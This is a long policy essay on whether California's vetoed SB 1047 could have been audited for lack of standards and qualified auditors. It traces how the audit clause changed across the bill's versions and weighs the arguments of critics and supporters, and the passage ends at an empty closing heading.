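# The missing-auditor objection to California's SB 1047

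## What SB 1047 would have required of auditors

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Among other things, it would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were complying with the law. Critics objected that no auditors could do this work yet and that they would have no standards to audit against. How strong this missing-auditor objection is depends partly on what the bill required of auditors, which lawmakers changed three times in the summer of 2024.

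The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which either took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, or were made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a cost of over $10 million. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more, or something comparably grave. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan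 for testing the model and limiting the risk of such harm. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail that an outsider could readily tell whether the developer had followed them, which would have given an auditor specific requirements to check.

### Audit, evaluation, standard, accreditation

The bill's list of definitions has no entry for "audit" or "auditor", so this section uses the following definitions. A compliance audit checks a developer's conduct and records against stated requirements. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An auditing standard is an agreed rule on what an auditor must examine, how to examine it, and what counts as passing. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor is competent and independent.

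Suppose a developer promises in its protocol that before each release, specialists will test whether the new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and that the company will hold the model back if it scores above a set limit. That test is a model evaluation. In a compliance audit some months later, an outsider reads the test logs and questions the manager in charge, using the test results as evidence to confirm that the company ran the test and respected the limit. An auditing standard would specify how many logs to read, whether to rerun any of the tests, and how large a departure from the protocol counts as a failure. Accreditation would be a finding, by the state or a professional body, that the outsider knows the field and does not depend on the developer for a living.

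Any one of these can be missing while the others are in place. A laboratory may be excellent at pathogen tests but have never audited a company. An experienced audit firm may have the staff and independence but find that nobody has written the criteria for passing.

### How the audit clause changed

*Bill Texts* (2024), from the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, lists twelve versions of the bill between February 7 and September 3. Those relevant to auditors start with the June 5 version.

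That text, as the legislative database LegiPlex reproduces it, did not firmly require developers to hire an outside auditor. A developer would have had to make sure that its staff carried out the protocol as written, partly by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". The bill would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would have set up an expressly "optional" accreditation process for auditors. Accreditation would have lasted three years, and accredited auditors would have certified that developers followed the best practices and standards that the Division itself had adopted.

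At its hearing on June 18, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made audits compulsory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The staff analysis gives no reason for choosing 2028. A senior executive would also have had to include such a certificate in the company's yearly declaration of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury. The committee struck the word "optional" and required accredited auditors to certify that developers met their duties under the bill itself, instead of the Division's standards. The Division would now approve auditors and also adjust the computing threshold for covered models, so according to the staff analysis it would decide both whom the law reached and how strictly. The committee therefore put a five-member Board of Frontier Models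 above it.

A shortage of auditors would have done the most damage under this version. If the Division had accredited nobody by 2028, no developer could lawfully have released a covered model in California. The committee's text also reworded the older duty about carrying out the protocol so that it covered audits "including through third-party auditors". That duty had no delayed start, so on one reading, developers would have needed outside auditors well before 2028.

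The certificate stayed in the bill for two weeks. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 1 on July 2, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy, and an amended text followed on July 3. That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), strikes out the certificate, the accreditation process and the reworded protocol duty. It replaces them with a duty to "annually retain a third-party auditor", with the same start date of January 1, 2028. The Division kept only an advisory role, issuing guidance on how to conduct an audit.

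The bill debated in early August had adopted the language of retaining an auditor about a month earlier, and it no longer made a model's release depend on the auditor's approval. A developer could have released a model even if the auditor found a dozen violations, though it would have had to send the report to the Division. If a developer hired no auditor, the July text let the Attorney General seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, even if no one had been harmed. For the cheapest newly trained covered model, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

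The last large changes came from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which passed the bill 11 to 3 on August 15. According to Tech Policy Press, the amendments followed engagement with industry. They abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred. They also gave the power to set audit rules to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), an existing state agency. Its rules would have been binding, while the Division's audit guidance would have been advisory.

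The start date also moved earlier, from January 1, 2028 to January 1, 2026. The August 22 text in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) already has the 2026 date. That text shows traces of other edits made since August 19, such as renumbered paragraphs, but no struck-out "2028" in the audit clause, so the date most likely changed in the August 19 version. The bill texts contain no explanation for the change.

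Under the July text, the Board of Frontier Models would have begun work on January 1, 2026, two years before the first audits. The final text would have started the Board and the audit duty on the same day, eliminating those two years of preparation.

| Version (2024) | Duty | Start | Who approves auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Audits of how staff carry out the protocol, by third parties "as appropriate" | No separate date | Frontier Model Division, in an optional process |
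| June 20 (from the June 18 hearing) | Certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | January 1, 2028 | Frontier Model Division |
| July 3 | Independent audit every year | January 1, 2028 | Nobody |
| August 22 and final text | Independent audit every year, under GovOps rules | January 1, 2026 (rules due by January 1, 2027) | Nobody |

### The final clause

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day. Under the audit clause, subdivision (e) of Section 22603, an auditor would have examined a developer's compliance with the whole section, which contains nearly all of the developer's safety duties.

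Much of this is a matter of records. Did the developer have a protocol with all the required parts, and publish a redacted copy? Did it put senior staff in charge, build the capability to shut the model down, keep its test results, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours? An auditor from another industry could learn to check such things. But Section 22603 also required "reasonable care" in choosing safeguards, and it forbade a developer to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Nobody can report on compliance with those duties without a view on whether the company's tests and safeguards were good enough. The California Legislature gave courts four considerations for judging reasonable care, which an auditor could have borrowed:

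- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

The bill made these relevant "but not conclusive". The auditor's work therefore fell somewhere between reviewing paperwork and judging AI risk on technical grounds, and the clause did not specify how much technical judgment was required.

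The bill's access clause would have entitled auditors to the unredacted materials they needed for the audit. The clause does not mention access to the model itself or require auditors to run evaluations. A separate provision would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Auditors could then have repeated a doubtful test if the developer let them use the model.

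The report had to assess in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply and the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. It also had to identify any violations the auditor had found and recommend improvements, and the lead auditor had to sign it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. The developer could redact only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. It had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available and for five years after that. The public could not obtain the report from the state through a records request.

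The clause required almost no qualifications. The auditor had to be a third party, conduct an independent audit and follow "best practices for auditors". The clause did not require a licence, accreditation, a test of technical knowledge or minimum experience. This partly weakens the missing-auditor objection, because a developer could have hired any willing outside firm, making a shortage of eligible auditors much less likely than under the June text. But it also lends the objection some support, since nobody would have vouched for the firm's competence.

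GovOps might later have narrowed the field of eligible auditors. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, it would have had to issue binding requirements to ensure, among other things, the "integrity" and "independence" of audits. It had to consider existing standards from federal and state law, industry self-regulation and standards bodies. The requirements also had to be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and from the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve them before they took effect.

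The bill sent to the governor would have required audits from January 1, 2026, but given GovOps until January 1, 2027, to issue rules for them. For up to a year, the only instruction on how to conduct an audit would have been the bill's phrase "best practices for auditors." GovOps could have finished the rules early, and a developer could have waited until late 2026 to hire an auditor, since the clause set no date for delivering the report. Even so, developers could lawfully have completed a full round of audits before California decided what an audit must include.

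The drafting shows some signs of haste. The audit clause requires auditors to follow the rules that GovOps issues under subdivision (d) of another section, but subdivision (d) covers computing thresholds and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). A court would probably have applied subdivision (e) anyway, since it explicitly mentions these audits and the bill was to be construed liberally. The penalty provision for auditors contains a similar mistake. It cites paragraph 6 of the audit clause, which requires the developer to publish the report, when the drafters presumably meant paragraph 7, which forbids auditors to make knowing misrepresentations. This mistake would have had little effect, because auditors were also liable for intentionally or recklessly violating any other part of the clause. The penalties ran up to $100,000 for repeat violations and $10 million in total for related ones.

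The consequences of skipping the audit were milder than they had been in July. The large civil penalty was still 10 percent of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but it now applied only to violations that caused death, injury, or the loss of or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A missing audit would seldom do any of that by itself. The Attorney General could still sue over it and ask for a court order, damages and legal costs. A senior executive also had to sign a yearly statement of compliance with Section 22603, including the audit requirement, and the bill protected employees who told the Attorney General that the company was in breach. A developer that had looked for an auditor and found none would still have been breaking the law, because the clause made no exception for it, but the most likely result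 was an order to hire one.

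## Whether there were standards to audit against

Spelled out in full, the objection about standards runs as follows:

1. An audit needs a settled yardstick, so that two competent auditors who see the same evidence reach roughly the same result.
2. In 2024, no settled yardstick existed for catastrophic risk from AI.
3. SB 1047 required audits anyway.
4. The audits would therefore have been arbitrary, with each auditor inventing a yardstick, or empty, with auditors checking only paperwork.

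None of the critics discussed here made the whole argument. Most asserted the second premise but applied it to developers, who would have had to test their models without agreed tests, and only one applied it to auditors.

### What the critics argued

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, criticized the audit requirement in an August 2 letter to Wiener. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, complained of a "lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks for assessing AI safety" across industries and applications. Without them, he wrote, the requirement would be "challenging for both auditors and the businesses" they audited.

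The point takes up part of one bullet in a fourteen-page letter that is mostly about startups, perjury, liability and open-source models. It is also mild, since a challenging audit may still be worth having. Ramaswamy also asked for more than the bill needed. SB 1047's auditors would have dealt with a short list of critical harms from the most expensive models, so they could have done without a safety metric that also suited medical or banking software. When he wrote, the bill required audits starting in January 2028, and he did not argue that the metrics would still be missing by then.

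Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the fullest case for the second premise. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". For example, she wrote, developers had no standardized evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. She also wrote that the bill required firms to adhere to guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did "not yet exist". Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition and repeated her sentence about guidance almost word for word, adding no evidence of its own.

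After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that researchers disagreed even about the field's scope and definitions. Neither of Lofgren's letters mentions auditors. The second came with a memo on the amendments by the committee's Democratic staff, but the copy on the committee's website does not include the memo.

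Two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association, asked Newsom to veto the bill on August 30. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), they argued that the bill assumed "standards exist to measure the risk" of misuse and error in frontier models, and that this was "simply not the case". By then the bill scheduled audits to start up to a year before the state's audit rules. The two groups did not mention this timing, although it was the best available evidence for a complaint about audits without standards.

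They wanted the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to build the standards. SIIA had already backed a similar proposal in March, when it and seven other groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, signed a letter published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). The groups wanted the Institute to finish its work before lawmakers considered safety protocols tied to its standards.

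Most of this criticism concerns model evaluations, but it extends to auditing because an auditor cannot judge whether a developer's testing was good enough if nobody knows what good testing looks like. However, the problem affects only duties that require a judgement of quality.

Some support for the second premise came from the bill's own side. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who called the amended bill "a strong framework", described a problem with fine-tuning. The original developer would have remained responsible for its model until someone else fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". According to OpenAI, its models began to change their behavior after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (small chunks of text). Leaked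 figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so a customer could alter a model with about one part in 65 million of its original training text. The staff considered whether a developer could guarantee safety across all fine-tuning between that amount and the legal threshold, and wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". An auditor would have had to assess how well a developer had handled a problem that the staff were not sure could be solved.

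### What the bill's supporters replied

Wiener answered Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). As sources of standards, he cited NIST's detailed July draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models and a set of safety commitments that leading developers had made in Seoul. He conceded that NIST had not yet issued final guidance, but argued that if lawmakers waited for standards to become "completely clear", they would never legislate.

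This is a fairly good answer to Lofgren's claim that the guidance did not exist. Besides the draft, Wiener cited a NIST document on generative AI from the same month, which recommended that developers test for capabilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Lofgren and Eshoo called NIST's general framework for managing AI risk a major milestone, and on August 19 they described standards as underdeveloped, without repeating that the guidance did not exist. The Seoul commitments also count against SIIA's complaint that the bill would make developers "attempt the impossible", because the largest developers had promised to do much of the testing voluntarily.

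Neither source was an auditing standard, however. Wiener described the NIST draft as a discussion of best practices for developers. An auditor could have turned it into a list of what careful developers do and looked for gaps in a company's protocol, but advice to developers does not define when a gap is large enough to count as a violation. NIST could also still have changed the draft. As for the Seoul commitments, Wiener himself argued in his letter that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments".

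Wiener's argument about waiting is a good reply to the trade groups, who wanted the federal institute to finish before California acted. It is weaker as a defense of early audits, because a legislature can impose safety duties immediately and postpone the audits. The bill did that when Wiener wrote, with audits more than three years away. He also argued that the bill could "robustly evolve over time" because it referred to NIST standards and industry best practices. Later in August, lawmakers moved the first audits up two years, to 2026.

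The bill's lack of fixed standards was partly deliberate. Wiener contrasted it with an "overly prescriptive approach" that would bind developers to rigid requirements. The flexibility was meant to suit a young technology, but where the bill left decisions to developers, an auditor would later have had to assess those decisions without a rule.

In an August 15 letter to Newsom, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats also claimed that the bill required developers to follow NIST guidance that did not exist. Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill would not make the guidance mandatory and that NIST had released guidance in July.

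The text supports him on the first count, although Lofgren's description fits the bill as it stood in the spring. Until June, the bill required developers to "implement all covered guidance", a term that included guidance from NIST and industry best practices. In their March letter, the trade groups had objected to similar wording, with good reason. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced that duty with a requirement only to "consider" applicable guidance. The California Legislature's final text uses the same verb, and none of its four considerations for judging reasonable care mentions NIST.

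Gandhi's answer leaves out the effect on auditors. The state's audit rules had to be consistent with federal guidance, so guidance that was optional for developers would have limited the binding rules for their auditors. If the federal agencies had published nothing relevant, GovOps could still have written its own rules, so the bill did not depend on NIST finishing its work. Auditors also had to check whether developers had met their duty to consider guidance. An auditor could have asked a company to show who had read the NIST draft and how the company had decided to respond.

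Courts can also give weight to nonbinding guidance. Andreessen Horowitz raised this as a criticism of proposed guidelines for open-source models, saying that courts and regulators often use such documents as indicators of what is reasonable. If that is right, NIST's guidance would gradually have given auditors some of the criteria that the firm, in the same letter, complained were missing.

An August amendment did more to address the critics' objection than either reply. Earlier versions of the bill required a protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. Ramaswamy had objected that the bill explained this phrase only by saying it did not mean full or practical certainty. The amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented the August amendments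 as the result of conversations with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders.

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care would have made an auditor's job easier. To decide whether a protocol gives reasonable assurance, an auditor must predict how dangerous the resulting model will be. To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, an auditor can investigate what the company knew, what it tested, and what similar companies did. SIIA's letter two weeks later still criticized the bill for expecting developers to "assure the safety of their models". That criticism was weaker by then, but still partly valid, because the final text kept an outright ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

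### An auditor hired in July 2026

Suppose Newsom had signed the bill, and a developer had released a covered model in March 2026 and hired an auditor on July 1, before GovOps issued its audit rules. The auditor would have had only the text of the law, the developer's unredacted files, and whatever NIST had published.

The auditor starts with the documents, checking them against yes-or-no requirements in SB 1047 itself. The bill lists nine things that a safety and security protocol must contain, among them a testing procedure and the conditions for shutting the model down. The auditor checks whether all nine are there, whether the developer published a redacted copy and replaced it within 30 days of any important change, and whether it sent the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing the model.

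Next, the auditor checks whether staff followed the protocol. Suppose the company promised to test whether the model helps untrained people plan how to make a dangerous pathogen, and to withhold the model if they complete more than 40 percent of a set of tasks. The logs show a result of 31 percent on February 10 and a release on March 3, so the company kept its promise. If the logs had shown a release after a result of 44 percent, or without a test, any competent auditor would have reported a violation. The objection is weak here because the developer has written the standard, in the objective terms that the law required.

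A developer can also write itself an easy protocol, and the public learns very little from faithful compliance with one. The duty of reasonable care therefore matters, but an auditor would have trouble judging whether a developer had met it. If the developer holds its models back at 40 percent, a competitor might do so at 20, and the auditor would have to decide whether 40 was reasonable. The auditor would also have to judge whether the tasks were hard enough and whether the testers should have tried fine-tuning the model first. General advice to test carefully does not settle the choice between 20 and 40.

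The auditor can start with the law's four considerations. One is how the protocol compares with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and the law requires every developer to publish one. But developers may redact their protocols to protect public safety or trade secrets, and the details of a pathogen test are an obvious thing to redact. The auditor can see its own client's full protocol but only the public version of everyone else's. Comparing protocols also won't show that a limit is too high if the whole industry is careless and sets similar limits.

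| Duty | What the auditor would examine | Yardstick in July 2026 | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a protocol with all nine parts and publish a redacted copy | Documents | The law | None |
| Follow the protocol | Test logs, release decisions, interviews | The developer's own protocol | Slight |
| Keep test records that let others repeat the procedure | The records, and perhaps an attempt to repeat a test | The law | Slight |
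| Be able to shut the model down promptly | Records or a drill | The law, which does not define "promptly" | Moderate |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Internal incident logs | The law, which covers only events that "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm | Moderate |
| Take reasonable care in testing and safeguards | The quality of the protocol, tests and safeguards | Four considerations, with no agreed threshold | Strong |
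| Release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | All of the above, and the test results themselves | No agreed measure | Strongest |

Even in the last two rows, the audit need not be arbitrary or empty, because the law asked the auditor for a detailed report instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. The auditor could report that the company set its limit at 40 percent and consulted no outside biologists, and recommend that it consult some before its next release. That would be informative to the Attorney General even if nobody could prove that 40 percent was the wrong limit.

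The same difficulty arises when the auditor must decide whether to list the 40 percent limit as a violation. One auditor might conclude that no careful company would set it so high, while another might accept it, and neither could cite a rule. Either report would go to the Attorney General, who could sue. The bill would not have penalized the auditors for an honest difference of opinion. The result of this part of the audit could have depended on which firm the developer hired.

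### Audit standards in 2026

SB 1047 was vetoed, so no auditor had to do this work under it, but the laws that states passed in 2026 give some idea of what an auditor could have borrowed. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported on September 10 that Newsom had signed two bills with "first-in-the-nation standards" for audits and independent assessments of AI systems. If these are the first, an auditor hired in July 2026 would have found no comparable standards in another state's law.

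One of the bills, SB 813, sets out how outside verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. The other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. GovOps has until January 1, 2029 to set up the registry, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. Standards of independence and integrity govern how auditors behave and make their reports more trustworthy, but they would not have helped the auditor in July 2026 choose between 20 percent and 40.

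According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version of AB 1405 required auditors to follow "generally accepted" industry best practices. SB 1047 had relied on much the same idea. Such an instruction lets the law keep up with the profession, but it gives little guidance until the profession has practices that most of its members accept.

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they have "substantially complied" with the state's new frontier AI law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In July, DLA Piper (2026) called it the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement and noted its provisions on auditors' independence, experience and access to materials. The word "substantially" leaves a familiar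 gap, because someone must decide how many tests a developer can miss and still comply.

In California, a developer's own promises are still the most definite standard to audit against. State law now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to CalMatters' summary. An auditor can compare a company's records with its framework, much as SB 1047's auditors could have compared them with a protocol.

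## Whether there were auditors able to do the work

Even with good standards, SB 1047 would have needed people to apply them. To audit a frontier AI developer, an outsider needs enough technical skill to understand the company's tests, access to its confidential records, and independence from the company, which pays for the audit. The other part of the objection is that too few organizations had all three.

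A shortage of auditors could have left developers with nobody to hire and so unable to comply, or let the few qualified auditors charge whatever they liked. Both were real risks under the June version of SB 1047, which called for accredited auditors. Under the final text, which let any outside firm do the work, a shortage was more likely to lead to bad audits by unqualified firms.

### What critics said in 2024 and later

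Critics of SB 1047 rarely made this argument in 2024. In their veto request, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association complained of missing standards but never mentioned auditors. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups warned of "burdensome compliance costs" in their August letter to Newsom but did not mention auditors either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature" without discussing audits.

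Besides the lack of metrics, Andreessen Horowitz complained that audits would burden startups more than large companies, and that competitors could obtain confidential reports through public records requests. The final bill exempted the reports from such requests. Neither complaint depends on a shortage of auditors.

Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at the Mercatus Center, came closer to this objection in a late August 2024 podcast debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. He imagined state rules that required auditors to examine how people use a model. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't see what users do with it, so it could never pass such an audit. Ball said he had not worked the idea out in detail. In his example, a badly written rule would make the audit impossible to pass, however many auditors there were.

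The 2024 forum post *What is SB 1047 for?* supported the bill but argued that for it to succeed, people would have to invent "good, third party auditing processes that are not just a bureaucratic sham". It called this a big scientific problem that nobody had solved yet.

The clearest statements of the supply argument date from 2025 and concern other bills. In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) opposed AB 1018, a bill on software that makes or assists important decisions about people, such as hiring. The coalition argued that because few auditors were available, an audit mandate would let them "charge inflated fees without competition" and would "effectively grant a monopoly". In August, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) opposed SB 503, a bill on AI in healthcare. It called the audit ecosystem "immature" and said companies might be unable to comply.

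In the same letter, the association told Newsom that the feasibility of audits had been one of the problems with SB 1047. It had not raised this in the veto request it signed a year earlier. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, instead remembered concerns that SB 1047's audit requirements were too stringent.

The argument about fees under AB 1018 does not apply well to SB 1047. AB 1018 applied to businesses of every size in many industries, so it could have sent many new customers to a few auditors. SB 1047 covered only the developers of the most expensive models, and a few competent teams could have audited all of them. These developers could also have afforded high fees, since a $2 million audit would have equaled 2 percent of the computing cost of the cheapest newly trained covered model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the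 bill, presumed in his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that the audit would be "highly affordable" at that scale, though he acknowledged that it was a real cost and that the subject was outside his expertise.

### The candidates in 2024

METR, a nonprofit research group, tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. In 2023, while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, its staff tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deceptive behavior in models and tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in September 2024. This experience in evaluating models would have helped either group judge whether a developer's tests were any good, but it was not experience in checking a company's conduct against a law. A developer could have asked either group to do an audit, but both were small and relied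 on developers' cooperation for their main work.

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that August. An auditor could have used the institutes' model evaluations as evidence, but both institutes were government bodies and not for hire, so a developer could not have retained either as its yearly auditor.

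Accounting firms were available for hire and had the opposite strengths. They audit companies every year, handle confidential records, and assess internal controls, which SB 1047 expressly required auditors to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites financial auditing as proof that outsiders can review highly sensitive information professionally. An accountant could have established that a developer ran its pathogen test on February 10 and that the right executive approved the release, but deciding whether the test was hard enough would have required a specialist.

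A developer could have combined a general auditor with technical specialists. An accounting firm might have led the audit, checked the logs and interviewed managers, and paid two biosecurity specialists to examine the pathogen test. Nothing in the audit clause forbade this, and its requirement that the "lead auditor" sign the report suggests that lawmakers expected teams. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia because a single organization may lack some of the expertise. Asking whether any single candidate had every skill therefore makes the supply argument look stronger than it is.

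The bill's supporters gave few details about who would do the audits. In the debate with Ball, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said that companies could "pick what auditor they want to use" and that state rules would prevent a "race to the bottom". He did not name an auditor in that explanation. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was more specific. In July, while defending himself against an accusation about his own company, he compared the bill's audits to the work of the accounting firm PwC.

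### The dispute over Gray Swan

Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools and launched publicly in mid-July 2024. His nonprofit's lobbying arm was sponsoring SB 1047, and he had testified for the bill on July 2. Gorrell (2024), of the online publication Pirate Wires, argued that this could be a significant conflict of interest, because Hendrycks might profit from a market the bill would create and gain power over the industry by shaping its safety standards.

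Hendrycks replied that the audits would mostly ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" rather than "was your testing good enough?" He also said that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer audits under SB 1047, and that he was not involved in any such work elsewhere. Gorrell was unconvinced, and wrote that even if another firm did the audits, developers might buy Gray Swan's tools to run the tests their safety protocols required. He also pointed out that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

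Hendrycks had a role in the company and his organization was promoting the bill, and neither fact was in dispute. The claim that he would control the audits was much weaker. Pirate Wires originally reported that the Frontier Model Division would be able to designate auditors, but later corrected this. The mistake fits the June version of the bill, which lawmakers had replaced two weeks earlier. Gorrell himself accepted that Gray Swan would not be the independent auditor, so the remaining possible conflict of interest was over sales of testing tools. Calvin had said in May that his organization gave technical advice on the bill, while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Soon after the dispute began, Hendrycks announced that he would give up his equity in Gray Swan and remain as an unpaid adviser.

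Hendrycks's description of the audits was only partly right, because auditors could not have assessed whether a developer had taken reasonable care without considering whether its testing was good enough. He therefore understated how much skill the job required and how hard it would be to find auditors.

Gray Swan also illustrates a problem that did not depend on who owned it. In a small field, the people who understand frontier models often work for the developers or sell them something. If a company sells a developer its testing software and then audits the tests, it is reviewing its own product. GovOps could have banned such arrangements, but only once it issued its audit rules.

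Auditors with few clients also find it harder to stay independent. An auditor with three clients may hesitate to report a violation because losing one would hurt it far more than it would hurt an auditor with 200. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. SB 1047 would have covered few developers, which would have made a shortage of auditors less likely but left those auditors more dependent on each client.

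### Would a mandate have produced auditors?

One reply to the supply argument is that firms won't start selling audits until someone has to buy them. Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, reported that only a handful of companies offered independent audits to makers of automated-decision tools, and that a state mandate could get the industry going. Even the California Chamber of Commerce seemed to accept that supply would follow demand, since it predicted a monopoly "today" and a "costly cottage industry tomorrow". The reply is convincing about the number of firms but less so about their skill, because a developer that only wants to satisfy the law has little reason to pay extra for an auditor who will find more problems.

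SB 1047 would have done little to correct this. Its penalties targeted dishonest or reckless auditors, so an honest one who did not understand the tests would probably have escaped them. A poor audit can also mislead the public. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where people believe an audit rules out fraud although auditors promise much less. Someone who heard that a developer had passed its SB 1047 audit might likewise have concluded that the model was safe, when the auditor had mainly checked records.

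More time would have helped auditors hire and train specialists. Lawmakers moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026, which left auditors as little as 15 months from the date of the veto. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the problem more seriously and delayed audits in a successor bill to let the "nascent industry" of AI auditors grow.

The damage from a shortage would also have depended on what happened to a developer without an auditor. If the state had accredited two audit firms that could each handle three developers a year, and ten developers each wanted to release a covered model, only six could have done so that year under the June text, which required a certificate before release. The other four would have had to wait. A developer losing $5 million in sales for every week of delay would pay far more than the normal fee to move up the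 queue, so the complaint about monopoly prices would have been a good objection to that version.

Under the final text, the four developers could have sold their models while they looked for an auditor, or hired a less experienced firm. The Attorney General would have gained little from a court order requiring them to hire an auditor if none existed. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in an August 7 letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, and stressed that it had no licensing regime. That was a fair description by August, but the certificate in the June text would have worked much like a licence.

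Anthropic, the developer of Claude, would have had to comply with the audit clause. In a July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) asked lawmakers to stop prescribing safety practices in such a young field and to drop the planned Frontier Model Division. The letter does not discuss auditors, but it describes how Anthropic's leaders spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. An outside auditor would have had at least as much trouble telling a violation of that policy from an unclear sentence. Anthropic also wanted the bill to relax its expectations for test procedures that outsiders could reproduce, which would have made the auditor's job harder.

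After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but it was still uneasy about how GovOps would set the audit rules and how auditors would apply the duty of reasonable care. It thought the result could be clear standards and a "well-functioning audit ecosystem" if the state implemented this part of the bill well, but that audits might otherwise "not focus on the core safety aspects of the bill". The company also listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable while the technology changed quickly.

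Anthropic thought the law might create a competent auditing profession, but worried that the state would direct auditors to the wrong things. This differs from the claim that the state had to wait for auditors. Ball described a similar danger in the podcast debate, that companies would check boxes on generic guidelines and become complacent until something went badly wrong. Hiring more auditors would not fix this, because an auditor could follow every step of a poor checklist and still miss a serious risk.

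### Auditors in 2025 and 2026

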